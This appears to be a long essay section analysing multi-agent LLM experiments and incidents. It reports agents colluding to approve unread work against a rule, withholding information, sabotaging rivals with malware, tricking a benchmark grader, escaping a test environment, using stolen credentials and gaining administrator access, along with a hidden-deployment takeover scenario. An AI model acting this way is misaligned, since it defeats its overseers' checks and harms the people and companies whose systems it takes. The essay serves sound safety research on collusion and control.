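Agents can also agree on the wrong culprit. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which agents tried to identify saboteurs among themselves and voted out suspects. GPT-5 aroused suspicion because technical problems had made it quiet. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found a hidden pattern in the white space of a script GPT-5 had written, and every other agent voted with it, although GPT-5 was innocent. It is better to vote on a suspicious proof than on a suspicious agent, because anyone who doubts the accusation can check whether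 the proof establishes the original statement.

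## Two experiments that change what helping pays

The OpenAI and DeepMind agents had many possible reasons to help one another, and nobody varied those reasons one at a time. Two controlled experiments from 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of what an agent earns by helping. In the first, pairs of agents shared a bonus that they could usually get by approving each other's work. In the second, agents could send each other information, but doing so neither raised nor lowered the sender's earnings. An agent that cares only about its own earnings should cooperate in the first experiment and be indifferent to helping in the second.

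### A bonus for approving unread work

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang devised the experiment with the shared bonus, in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents worked through a sequence of ten episodes together. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used the same set-up and describe the steps in each episode:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as checking some code for bugs or searching a database.
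2. The two exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Both agents learn whether the verdicts were right and get their points. Each then writes a private note, which it keeps for later episodes.

The rule let an agent accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of how the partner had done it. The logs were typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent could send only about 1,000. Under the rule, agents could therefore only reject their partner's work, even though it was correct in 87% of episodes.

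Each agent got 10 points for every correct verdict, its own or its partner's. At 87%, the average points for each agent are:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 17.4 | 10 |
| A rejects | 10 | 2.6 |

A gains 7.4 points by accepting, whatever B does. Neither agent can gain by defecting, so this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the collaboration is easier to sustain than a price cartel. An agent can gain from breaking the rule without trusting its partner or agreeing on anything with it.

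An agent that cared only about points, and knew how often its partner was right, would accept from the start. But the instructions were to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so an agent that followed them strictly would reject every time. Almost none of the pairs did either. Luo and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept without the log. They report that this never happened in the first episode but happened at some point in 93.6% of the sequences, across ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, collusion became the norm in 79% of cases, and 66% of all episodes were collusive.

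On a subset of ten sequences per model, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to over 80% for three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the best at the tasks. Opus's result partly fits the payoffs, since an agent loses more by rejecting its partners' work when they are right more often. But Gemma's partners were right 86% of the time, so it had almost as much to gain from colluding as the others, yet it mostly kept to the rule.

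### Three routes to the same bonus

Rzeczpospolita describes three ways in which pairs came to collude, each typical of a different model:

- Pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash agents usually agreed openly (90% of cases). They noted that the log would never fit and proposed that both should accept.
- With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually followed the other (62.5%). One accepted unread work, the bonus arrived, and its partner then lowered its own standards.
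- Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same conclusion in parallel, without discussing it (68%).

Only the open agreements are clearly cooperation. The agents that followed a partner may have been imitating it or learning from the bonus for accepting. The Opus agents hardly needed each other. Each could see that its correct partner had been rejected and that accepting would have earned the missing points.

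The agents' private notes show how this happened. One agent rejected its partner's work, as the rule required, and learned that the verdict was wrong. After a few such episodes it wrote that it "shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then it accepted. In the published transcripts of 100 agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, Luo and colleagues found that 98 had written a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting work accepted it in the next episode 64% of the time after writing such a note, compared with 11% after other notes. For Opus the figures were 97% and 0%.

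### When the bonus changes or stops

Shi and colleagues also tried giving agents points for accepting, whether or not the work was correct. Accepting now earned points every time, so an agent that wanted only points should have accepted more often. But the rate of collusion among Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72% to zero. Rzeczpospolita's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by a higher purpose, which was judging the work correctly.

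That seems plausible to me, though the evidence comes from one model, and the agents may also have seen a reward for approving anything as a bribe or a test. If the explanation is right, the original bonus worked partly because the agents had a respectable reason to accept it. Their instructions to follow the rule and to judge correctly conflicted, and they could infer from the points which one mattered.

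Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used a shorter version of the game with three models to test whether collusion lasts once the reason for it has gone. Pairs that never received rewards or feedback never colluded in 45 runs of ten episodes each, so the bonus, or the feedback that came with it, starts the collusion. Cahyono then let other pairs play with the bonus until both agents had accepted in two episodes, saved their histories, and continued each history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both accepted.

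| Condition after collusion formed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Bonus stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Bonus stops and memory is wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If partners are right 87% of the time, a 10-point penalty makes accepting worth −1.3 points on average and rejecting 1.3. Agents that responded only to payoffs would have stopped accepting. The agents had only four episodes to infer the penalty from their scores, which may partly explain why they continued. But that doesn't explain the behavior of the pairs that knew the bonus had ended. One Gemini agent wrote that it was torn now that there were no rewards, and then accepted anyway.

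Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, so the habit must have been stored there. In a small pilot with five GPT-6 Luna pairs, Cahyono let agents remember only the last five episodes. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and then stopped. Pairs with a full memory kept colluding for all ten episodes of the test. An agent can apparently keep doing something because it remembers that it was once rewarded for it.

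Did the agents care about their partners? Three of Cahyono's results suggest that they mostly didn't:

- When he replaced one agent with a newcomer and stopped the bonus, the newcomer always rejected. The agent that stayed still accepted the newcomer's work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. A player that cooperates only with those who return the favour would have stopped.
- In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6 Luna agents whether they had received the full log. A truthful "no" would lose the partner 10 points. All 60 answers from colluding agents were truthful.
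- When Cahyono removed the character limit, so that the logs could get through, and planted faults in one agent's work, the other accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

So the agents probably retained a belief that a summary was good enough, rather than loyalty to their partners. The audit is a particularly clean test of this because lying would have helped the partner without directly harming the agent. By contrast, some of the OpenAI agents risked their own tasks for others. The results may also depend on the type of task. When GPT-6 Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the bonus had stopped nearly ended the collusion (1 of 25 episodes), though only five pairs took part.

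### Help that costs nothing and earns nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed all reward for helping. Ten copies of one model worked for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent started with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. A public directory showed who held each piece, so agents knew whom to ask, and they could send unlimited messages.

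Agents kept a copy of any information they sent. Each completed task added $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submitted it and nothing to that of the agents that supplied the information. But the instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. An agent with this goal should have sent everything anyone asked for, while one that cared only about its own revenue had no direct reason to send information or to withhold it.

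The best policy for an agent is to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit a task as soon as it has all four pieces. Asking takes one round and submitting takes another, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times and compared them with the program.

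To find out whether the models were unwilling to help or just bad at the work, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of the program's total.

| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Answers automated |
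|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 completed 95% as many tasks as the program when answers were automatic, so it was able to do the job. It completed only 17% as many when it had to rely on other copies of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It answered requests readily but was poor at making them.

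Even a little withholding makes tasks much harder to complete because each one needs several pieces. If an agent needs four pieces and has a 95% chance of getting each, it has an 81% chance of getting all four on the first try. At 60%, the share of requests o3 answered, the chance is 13%. These figures are only a rough guide because agents could ask again or ask someone else.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking, and its score. But with only eight models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study can't rule out a moderate link in either direction. It does show that a capable model can do badly, since o3 completed a third as many tasks as the smaller o3-mini.

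### Unwilling, or just confused?

The agents' private reasoning suggests that o3 withheld information deliberately. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 recorded thoughts for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting oneself first, and found them in 39% of o3's thoughts and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need", although it would still have had its own copy of the information after sending it.

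This is closer to bargaining than to indifference. An agent that wants to maximize its own earnings might hold back a piece of information to get another in return. But bargaining worked badly even for a selfish agent. If ten copies of o3 all wait for someone else to send first, none of them can finish a task. The agents treated information as scarce, probably because in most negotiations in their training data, people give something up when they trade.

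The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also class as unwilling. It answered 95% of requests in the normal version, and only 0.1% of its thoughts contained the telltale phrases. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests for it. The extra requests could easily have overwhelmed the model, but they can't have made a willing model unwilling. In that version it also submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have completed, a failure unrelated to sharing. Automating the requests was meant to isolate willingness, but it seems to have made the whole job harder for some models.

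Yadav and colleagues tried three ways to get the agents to do better:

- Spelling out the policy of asking, sending and submitting raised o3's total by 83%, and roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's.
- A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task was worth, nearly tripled o3's total, from 34 tasks to 100. GPT-5-mini's rose by 75%.
- Hiding other agents' revenues, public system messages and the agents' own past thoughts more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low total, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%.

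The bonus made sharing profitable, so the jump in o3's output is good evidence that payoffs matter. The result is also the best evidence that other factors matter, because o3 still answered only 69% of requests when the bonus rewarded it for answering and its instructions told it to maximise the group's revenue. It reached about half of the program's total. Clear instructions improved GPT-5-mini's performance more than the bonus did, although the test with automatic requests had classed it as unwilling. For that model, at least, the problem may have been a lack of information about what cooperating involved.

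All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence about today's models. Developers can still run the same test on new models, and a failure would be hard to excuse.

### Rival teams and larger groups

Rivalry with outsiders may also change how agents treat their partners. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had six copies of a small open model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with neutral names for the two moves. When each copy played for itself, Qwen3 cooperated in 22% of moves and Phi-4 in 21%. When the six formed two rival teams and played both teammates and opponents, the rates rose to 32% and 43%, mostly because teammates cooperated more with each other. A third model, Cogito, cooperated about half the time or more in every version and seemed to understand the game less well. But agents in teams were told to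 get the highest team score as well as the highest personal score, while agents without teams had only the personal goal. Two teammates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so cooperating with a teammate is always best for the team. The team goal alone could therefore explain the increase. A fairer comparison would give agents that goal without a rival team.

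Having more partners doesn't always help, even when everyone is willing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares 45 agents that shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 software projects with agents that worked separately. In the places that both searched, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same computation. The task divides easily, so agents have little need of each other. The group found 266 flaws in total and the separate agents found 21, but the group used about four times as much computation, and about half of its finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look.

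When the work doesn't divide so easily, a larger group can do worse. Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together. With the older models, the share of changes that made it into the finished program fell as the group grew from 10 agents to 80, because the agents' changes conflicted. Most of the newer models avoided this by rarely editing each other's files. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 completed about as many tasks with 20 agents as with 10, although the best possible total had doubled. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found that adding agents can help or hurt. The Decoder reports a range from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline, depending on the task.

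Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, and only the facts that each agent held alone pointed to the right one. With most models, the groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached about 85%. The gain g, used earlier to decide when cooperation is worthwhile, depends on whether agents share the relevant facts and whether the others listen, and adding agents doesn't guarantee either. Similarity between agents doesn't help much. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

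### How far payoffs explain what agents do

Payoffs explain a good deal about when agents start to cooperate. In Cahyono's experiment, no pair approved unread work when there was no bonus. With a small bonus, o3 shared far more. But different models behaved very differently under the same payoffs. The most direct evidence for why comes from an experiment in which Luo and colleagues changed only the training.

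They first considered correcting the payoffs. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If its partner is right with probability p, accepting without checking is worth p − (1 − p)(1 + λ), and rejecting is worth (1 − p) − p. Accepting is the better choice if

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the penalty has to be more than 11 times the ordinary reward to stop it, and at p = 0.95, more than 36 times. So the better the agents get at their work, the harder it is to make them check each other by punishing mistakes.

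Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6 to base its verdicts on evidence. In training, accepting without the log counted as −1 and rejecting as 0, whether or not the work was correct. The points the agents saw in the game stayed the same, so breaking the rule still earned points. After 192 practice sequences of six episodes each, the share of collusive episodes in the full game fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents were about as good at their own tasks as before. Because they kept rejecting, the trained agents found out more than three times as often as the untrained ones that a rejection had been wrong. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69%.

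This comparison holds the payoffs fixed and varies the training, and we have no such comparison for the OpenAI agents. The training taught one rule in one game, so the comparison doesn't show how a general willingness to help would arise. But it shows that an agent can see a gain from going along with its partner, hear about that gain in almost every episode, and still not take it.

o3 is the reverse case. It had an instruction to maximise the group's revenue, colleagues that were copies of itself, and a way to help them that cost nothing, and it still left about 40% of their requests unanswered. An agent that pursued its assigned goal consistently would have helped simply because helping served that goal. The argument that agents will turn to one another because it is useful therefore assumes more than a goal and a gain. The agent also has to recognise a free exchange for what it is, and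 o3, which was good enough at everything else in the job, mostly saw a negotiation.

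## Which goals a large group of agents can share

Yadav and colleagues gave every agent in their experiment the same instruction, to maximise the whole group's revenue. Agents that meet by chance may have different tasks, in which case they have a reason to work together only on things that help them all. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that as such a group grows and its members' goals become more varied, its joint projects will increasingly be convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost anything.

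### Four agents with different tasks

A larger group can do more, because some projects are too big for a few agents. But each new member also has its own needs, so fewer subgoals are useful to everyone. Suppose four agents have these tasks:

| Useful subgoal | Repair a program | Prove a theorem in Lean | Forecast the weather | Translate a poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's older versions | Yes | No | No | No |
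| A tool that finds errors in code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| More computing time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A way to exchange messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent repairing the program could use all five subgoals, and it shares four of them with the agent proving the theorem. When the forecaster joins, three subgoals still help everyone, and when the translator joins, only internet access and messages do. The more specific subgoals dropped out because at least one agent had no use for them, not because any agent became more ambitious.

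As a group grows, narrow subgoals quickly stop being useful to every member. If a subgoal has a 50% chance of helping any given agent, independently of the others, the chance that it helps all ten members of a group is about 0.1%. For a subgoal with a 99% chance of helping each agent, it is about 90%. But in a group of 1,200, even a subgoal with a 99.9% chance of helping each agent has only a 30% chance of helping them all, so a very large group will rarely find a subgoal that helps everyone. According to the post, large coalitions should still form around general subgoals, provided that agents can achieve more together than they could in total separately. A project doesn't have to help everyone to go ahead. If it needs 300 agents, it is enough that it helps a quarter of the 1,200.

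Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence depends on how well an agent reasons and how much its goal demands. The post adds the number and variety of agents, and predicts that groups will favour slightly different subgoals than a single agent would. Groups should want better ways to communicate and organise, and prefer resources they can share freely. If 1,200 agents divide $1,200, each gets a dollar, but all of them can use the same administrator's login.

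According to the post, one version of this idea is trivial, another is false, and a version in between is useful. The nearly trivial version is that only general subgoals can help a very varied group. But agents may not work on those subgoals, because each agent benefits from shared internet access, for example, even if the others do all the work. The argument therefore holds only if agents expect something in return for helping, or are willing to help without it, as many of the OpenAI agents were.

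### From single solutions to a general cheat

The message board seems to fit the argument well. METR found that most messages in the first hours were about valid solutions to particular tasks. By 10 July, most were about tricking the grader, which would have helped with any task in the benchmark. Agents with the same task teamed up to solve it or cheat on it, while dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked on cheats that would help them all.

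The agents also worked on things with no direct link to any task, such as better internet access and ways to share files. METR paraphrases one agent as reasoning that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. METR tagged agents' reasons for joining the attack, and two-thirds of the tagged agents also wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. By 13 July, agents had administrator access to the service that hosted their board, but METR isn't sure whether or how they used it.

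But the general cheat has a simpler explanation. METR describes the agents with impossible tasks as having a "common objective" from the start. They all wanted to pass ExploitGym and believed they faced the same strict grader. A way to fool that grader would be worthless to an agent with an unrelated task, such as translating a poem, but it was useful to nearly every agent on the board.

The timing also counts against the idea that group size drove the shift. An agent posted a general way to work out the flags within an hour of the first message, and two hours later only 53 agents had posted anything. And agents whose own tasks were impossible would have given up on individual solutions however many others were on the board.

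The wish for general capabilities is harder to explain by the shared benchmark alone, and two cases from outside the July tests suggest that agents with other kinds of tasks also seek wider access. On 26 June, agents with different tasks were helping one another on an earlier board, and one gained full administrator access to the service that hosted the board. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an OpenAI agent whose biology task needed a tool that was missing or broken. That agent also broke out of its test environment and cheated. But the biology example doesn't involve a group, so it is equally good evidence for ordinary instrumental convergence.

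To test the argument about crowds, researchers would have to keep the number of agents fixed and vary how different their tasks are. If 100 agents with 100 kinds of harmless task spent much more of their joint effort on general tools than 100 agents taking one benchmark, that would be good evidence that variety matters. Repeating the comparison with ten agents would show whether the number of agents matters too.

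### Power that no member's task calls for

If the argument about crowds is right, a group of agents could seek broad power even though every member has a modest task. An agent doesn't need control of a company's computers to repair a program or translate a poem, but that control might help each of a thousand agents a little, and together they might be able to get it. Most stories about AI catastrophe instead involve a very capable system with an ambitious goal.

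The members of a large group could harm people without sharing any hostility toward them. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find useful information there, and they had no quarrel with the company. A group would harm people because they own what it wants, or because they could shut it down.

In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom quotes a sceptic named Buckley, who told Live Science that the models "didn't develop their own agenda" and that people had underestimated how the models would pursue the objective they were given. Buckley seems broadly right about the goals the agents started with, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the argument about large groups of agents doesn't require any of them to develop a new agenda.

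Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent translating a poem has no such chance, but a large group that pools its abilities could have a much better chance. But modest tasks end, and an agent that has finished its translation has no further use for the group's power unless it has adopted the group's goals.

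### The Cooperative AI Foundation's four lessons

The Cooperative AI Foundation draws four lessons from the OpenAI incident, AISI's tests and an espionage campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude. One is that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe, as the fake proofs in DeepMind's library showed. The Foundation also cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who showed that agents that accept human correction individually can fail to accept it as a group.

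Copies of a model can also go wrong together. An agent may behave well in almost every situation but badly in one kind. If a thousand copies meet that kind of situation at once, or pick up the same bad idea from one another, they may all start behaving badly within hours, even if none had been hiding a plan. The Foundation therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family. It also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is easy to limit for now.

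The lesson closest to the argument about crowds is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they grew from. The Foundation gives three reasons:

- Agents with ambitious goals get stuck more often, so they look for help more often.
- If members sometimes pick up new goals, the ambitious ones give them more reason to recruit others, so those goals spread.
- If people or accidents keep breaking groups up, the persistent ones survive.

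This concerns what groups want for its own sake, whereas the argument about crowds is about the means to their goals. A group could become much better at getting access and resources while its members still wanted only to pass a test.

The Foundation concedes that the OpenAI incident is mixed evidence for this lesson. The agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and the group kept to its unambitious goal of beating the benchmark. The Foundation's example of persistence is that agents set up a new board after OpenAI wiped the old one. But the July agents were new instances, so this shows how easily agents come up with the idea of a board, not that the more persistent agents survived. Selection could still happen through training if later models learn from what such groups did.

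Training against one failure can encourage another, so a developer who worries only about collusion could end up with agents that fight. Training agents to work as a team can make them too ready to defer to one another. If developers instead reward each agent for its share of the result, agents may claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it. Competitive training could produce agents that exploit their partners, and the Foundation points to the cartels and lies in Vending-Bench Arena.

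### What Cotra expects next

Cotra considers the motives in the OpenAI incident much more worrying than anything researchers had seen six months earlier. At that time, an agent that cheated would typically edit the tests for its own code, which took minutes. The agents on the board took on projects that might have needed weeks. They also gathered resources for what she calls "instrumental convergence-type reasons", without a definite idea of how the resources would help them cheat.

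She is most comforted that the agents hardly thought about people, but she doubts that this would last. They got most of their ideas about the grader from the ExploitGym paper. If they had learned from it that people would read their transcripts, she thinks they would probably have started equally ambitious projects to fool people. That is plausible, since GPT-5.6 Sol is also a chatbot that can give sensible advice about somebody's mother, but nobody can now test it on the internal model.

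Cotra's main worry is a rogue deployment, meaning agents running on a company's computers without anyone there knowing about them. Each agent on the board had a fixed budget and kept thinking about how much was left, and recruiters mostly looked for volunteers with little budget remaining. The agents would have had a strong reason to launch new ones if they could, and could have assigned the new agents to work on cheating full time. Cotra thinks they lacked the permissions to do this in the days METR studied, though a later group that gained control of a computing cluster on 19 July may have had them. That group was so conspicuous that it alerted OpenAI's security staff, who soon shut it down.

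When the report came out at the end of August, Cotra thought agents would quite likely be able to sustain a hidden deployment within six months unless security improved dramatically. Such a group could then recruit each new model the company trained, and might eventually control the company's AI research. Each of these steps is uncertain, and Cotra says the difficulty depends on a company's security, which she can't fully judge. The incident is good evidence that agents would have a reason to try, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed.

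### Groups that split

The argument about crowds assumes that the members' goals don't conflict. When they do, agents can end up fighting over a convergent subgoal. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several agents in charge of one program. Some were told to convert it to one programming language and some to another. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some sabotaged the others with self-replicating malware. Control of the program was useful to all of them, but each was worse off if a rival had it.

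Agents can also object to their group's methods. The Next Web reports that about a quarter of the agents in DeepMind's group turned to audits, boycotts and complaints. METR found an OpenAI agent that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. Another could delete or restart the company's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials.

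If a project needs every agent's consent, an ethical objection should block a large group more often than a small one. Suppose each agent has an independent 2% chance of objecting. A group of ten will contain at least one objector about 18% of the time, and a group of 100 about 87% of the time. But on the message board, an agent's refusal stopped a project only when the other agents chose to respect it. Otherwise, the group continued with one fewer worker.

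*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* also suggests that agents that dislike where a group is heading could band together to stop it. The post concedes that this is more fragile than the original effect, because the objectors have to notice what is happening and organise in time, and other agents may have reason to organise against them.

Coordination also gets harder as groups grow. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs, so they need shared boards or coordinators, and both can fail. Anthropic finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a request and return a result, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A varied group consists of such peers. The OpenAI agents had an easier time because nearly all of them were copies of one model taking one benchmark.

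### When people are the better partners

People can often offer an agent more than other agents can. People can grant permission, pay for computing time, repair equipment and explain what a task is for. A thousand copies of one model may all lack the same knowledge. Whether an agent asks people for what it needs or takes it depends on which is more likely to succeed.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finishing its task. Asking people for more computing time raises that chance by 30 percentage points, but explaining and waiting lower it by 5, for a net gain of 25. If the agent takes the computing time without asking, it gains 40 points if nobody notices and loses its original 20 if somebody does. If the probability of getting caught is d, taking the time raises its chance by 40 − 60d points on average, so asking is better when d is more than 25%.

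A lone agent with a 30% chance of getting caught should ask rather than take, since taking would gain it 22 points and asking would gain it 25. If a group's shared tools cut the risk to 20%, taking becomes the better choice, at 28 points. But suppose the agent will also need people for later tasks, and would lose help worth another 40 points if it were caught. Taking would then gain it only 20 points, so it should still ask.

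An agent that stops running after one task has no later tasks of its own to protect by keeping people's trust, so it would have this reason for restraint only if it cared about the agents that came after it. Many agents on the message board seemed to care about their peers. That altruism made the group more capable, and in other circumstances it might also make its members more careful about losing people's trust.

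People disagree about how long AI systems will need humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this point is close, while Lee thinks it might never come. If Lee is right, even a very powerful group of AI systems would have a reason to keep people alive and working. It would have much less reason to respect their wishes, because it could depend on engineers to run power stations and still take over a company's computers.

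People can also make themselves more useful to agents. The OpenAI agents with impossible tasks had little to gain from telling anyone, because a report wouldn't have counted as passing. If a developer gave full credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, and answered before the agent's budget ran out, telling a person would be the easiest way to succeed. The developer would have to check the reports, since an agent could also report a hard task as impossible.
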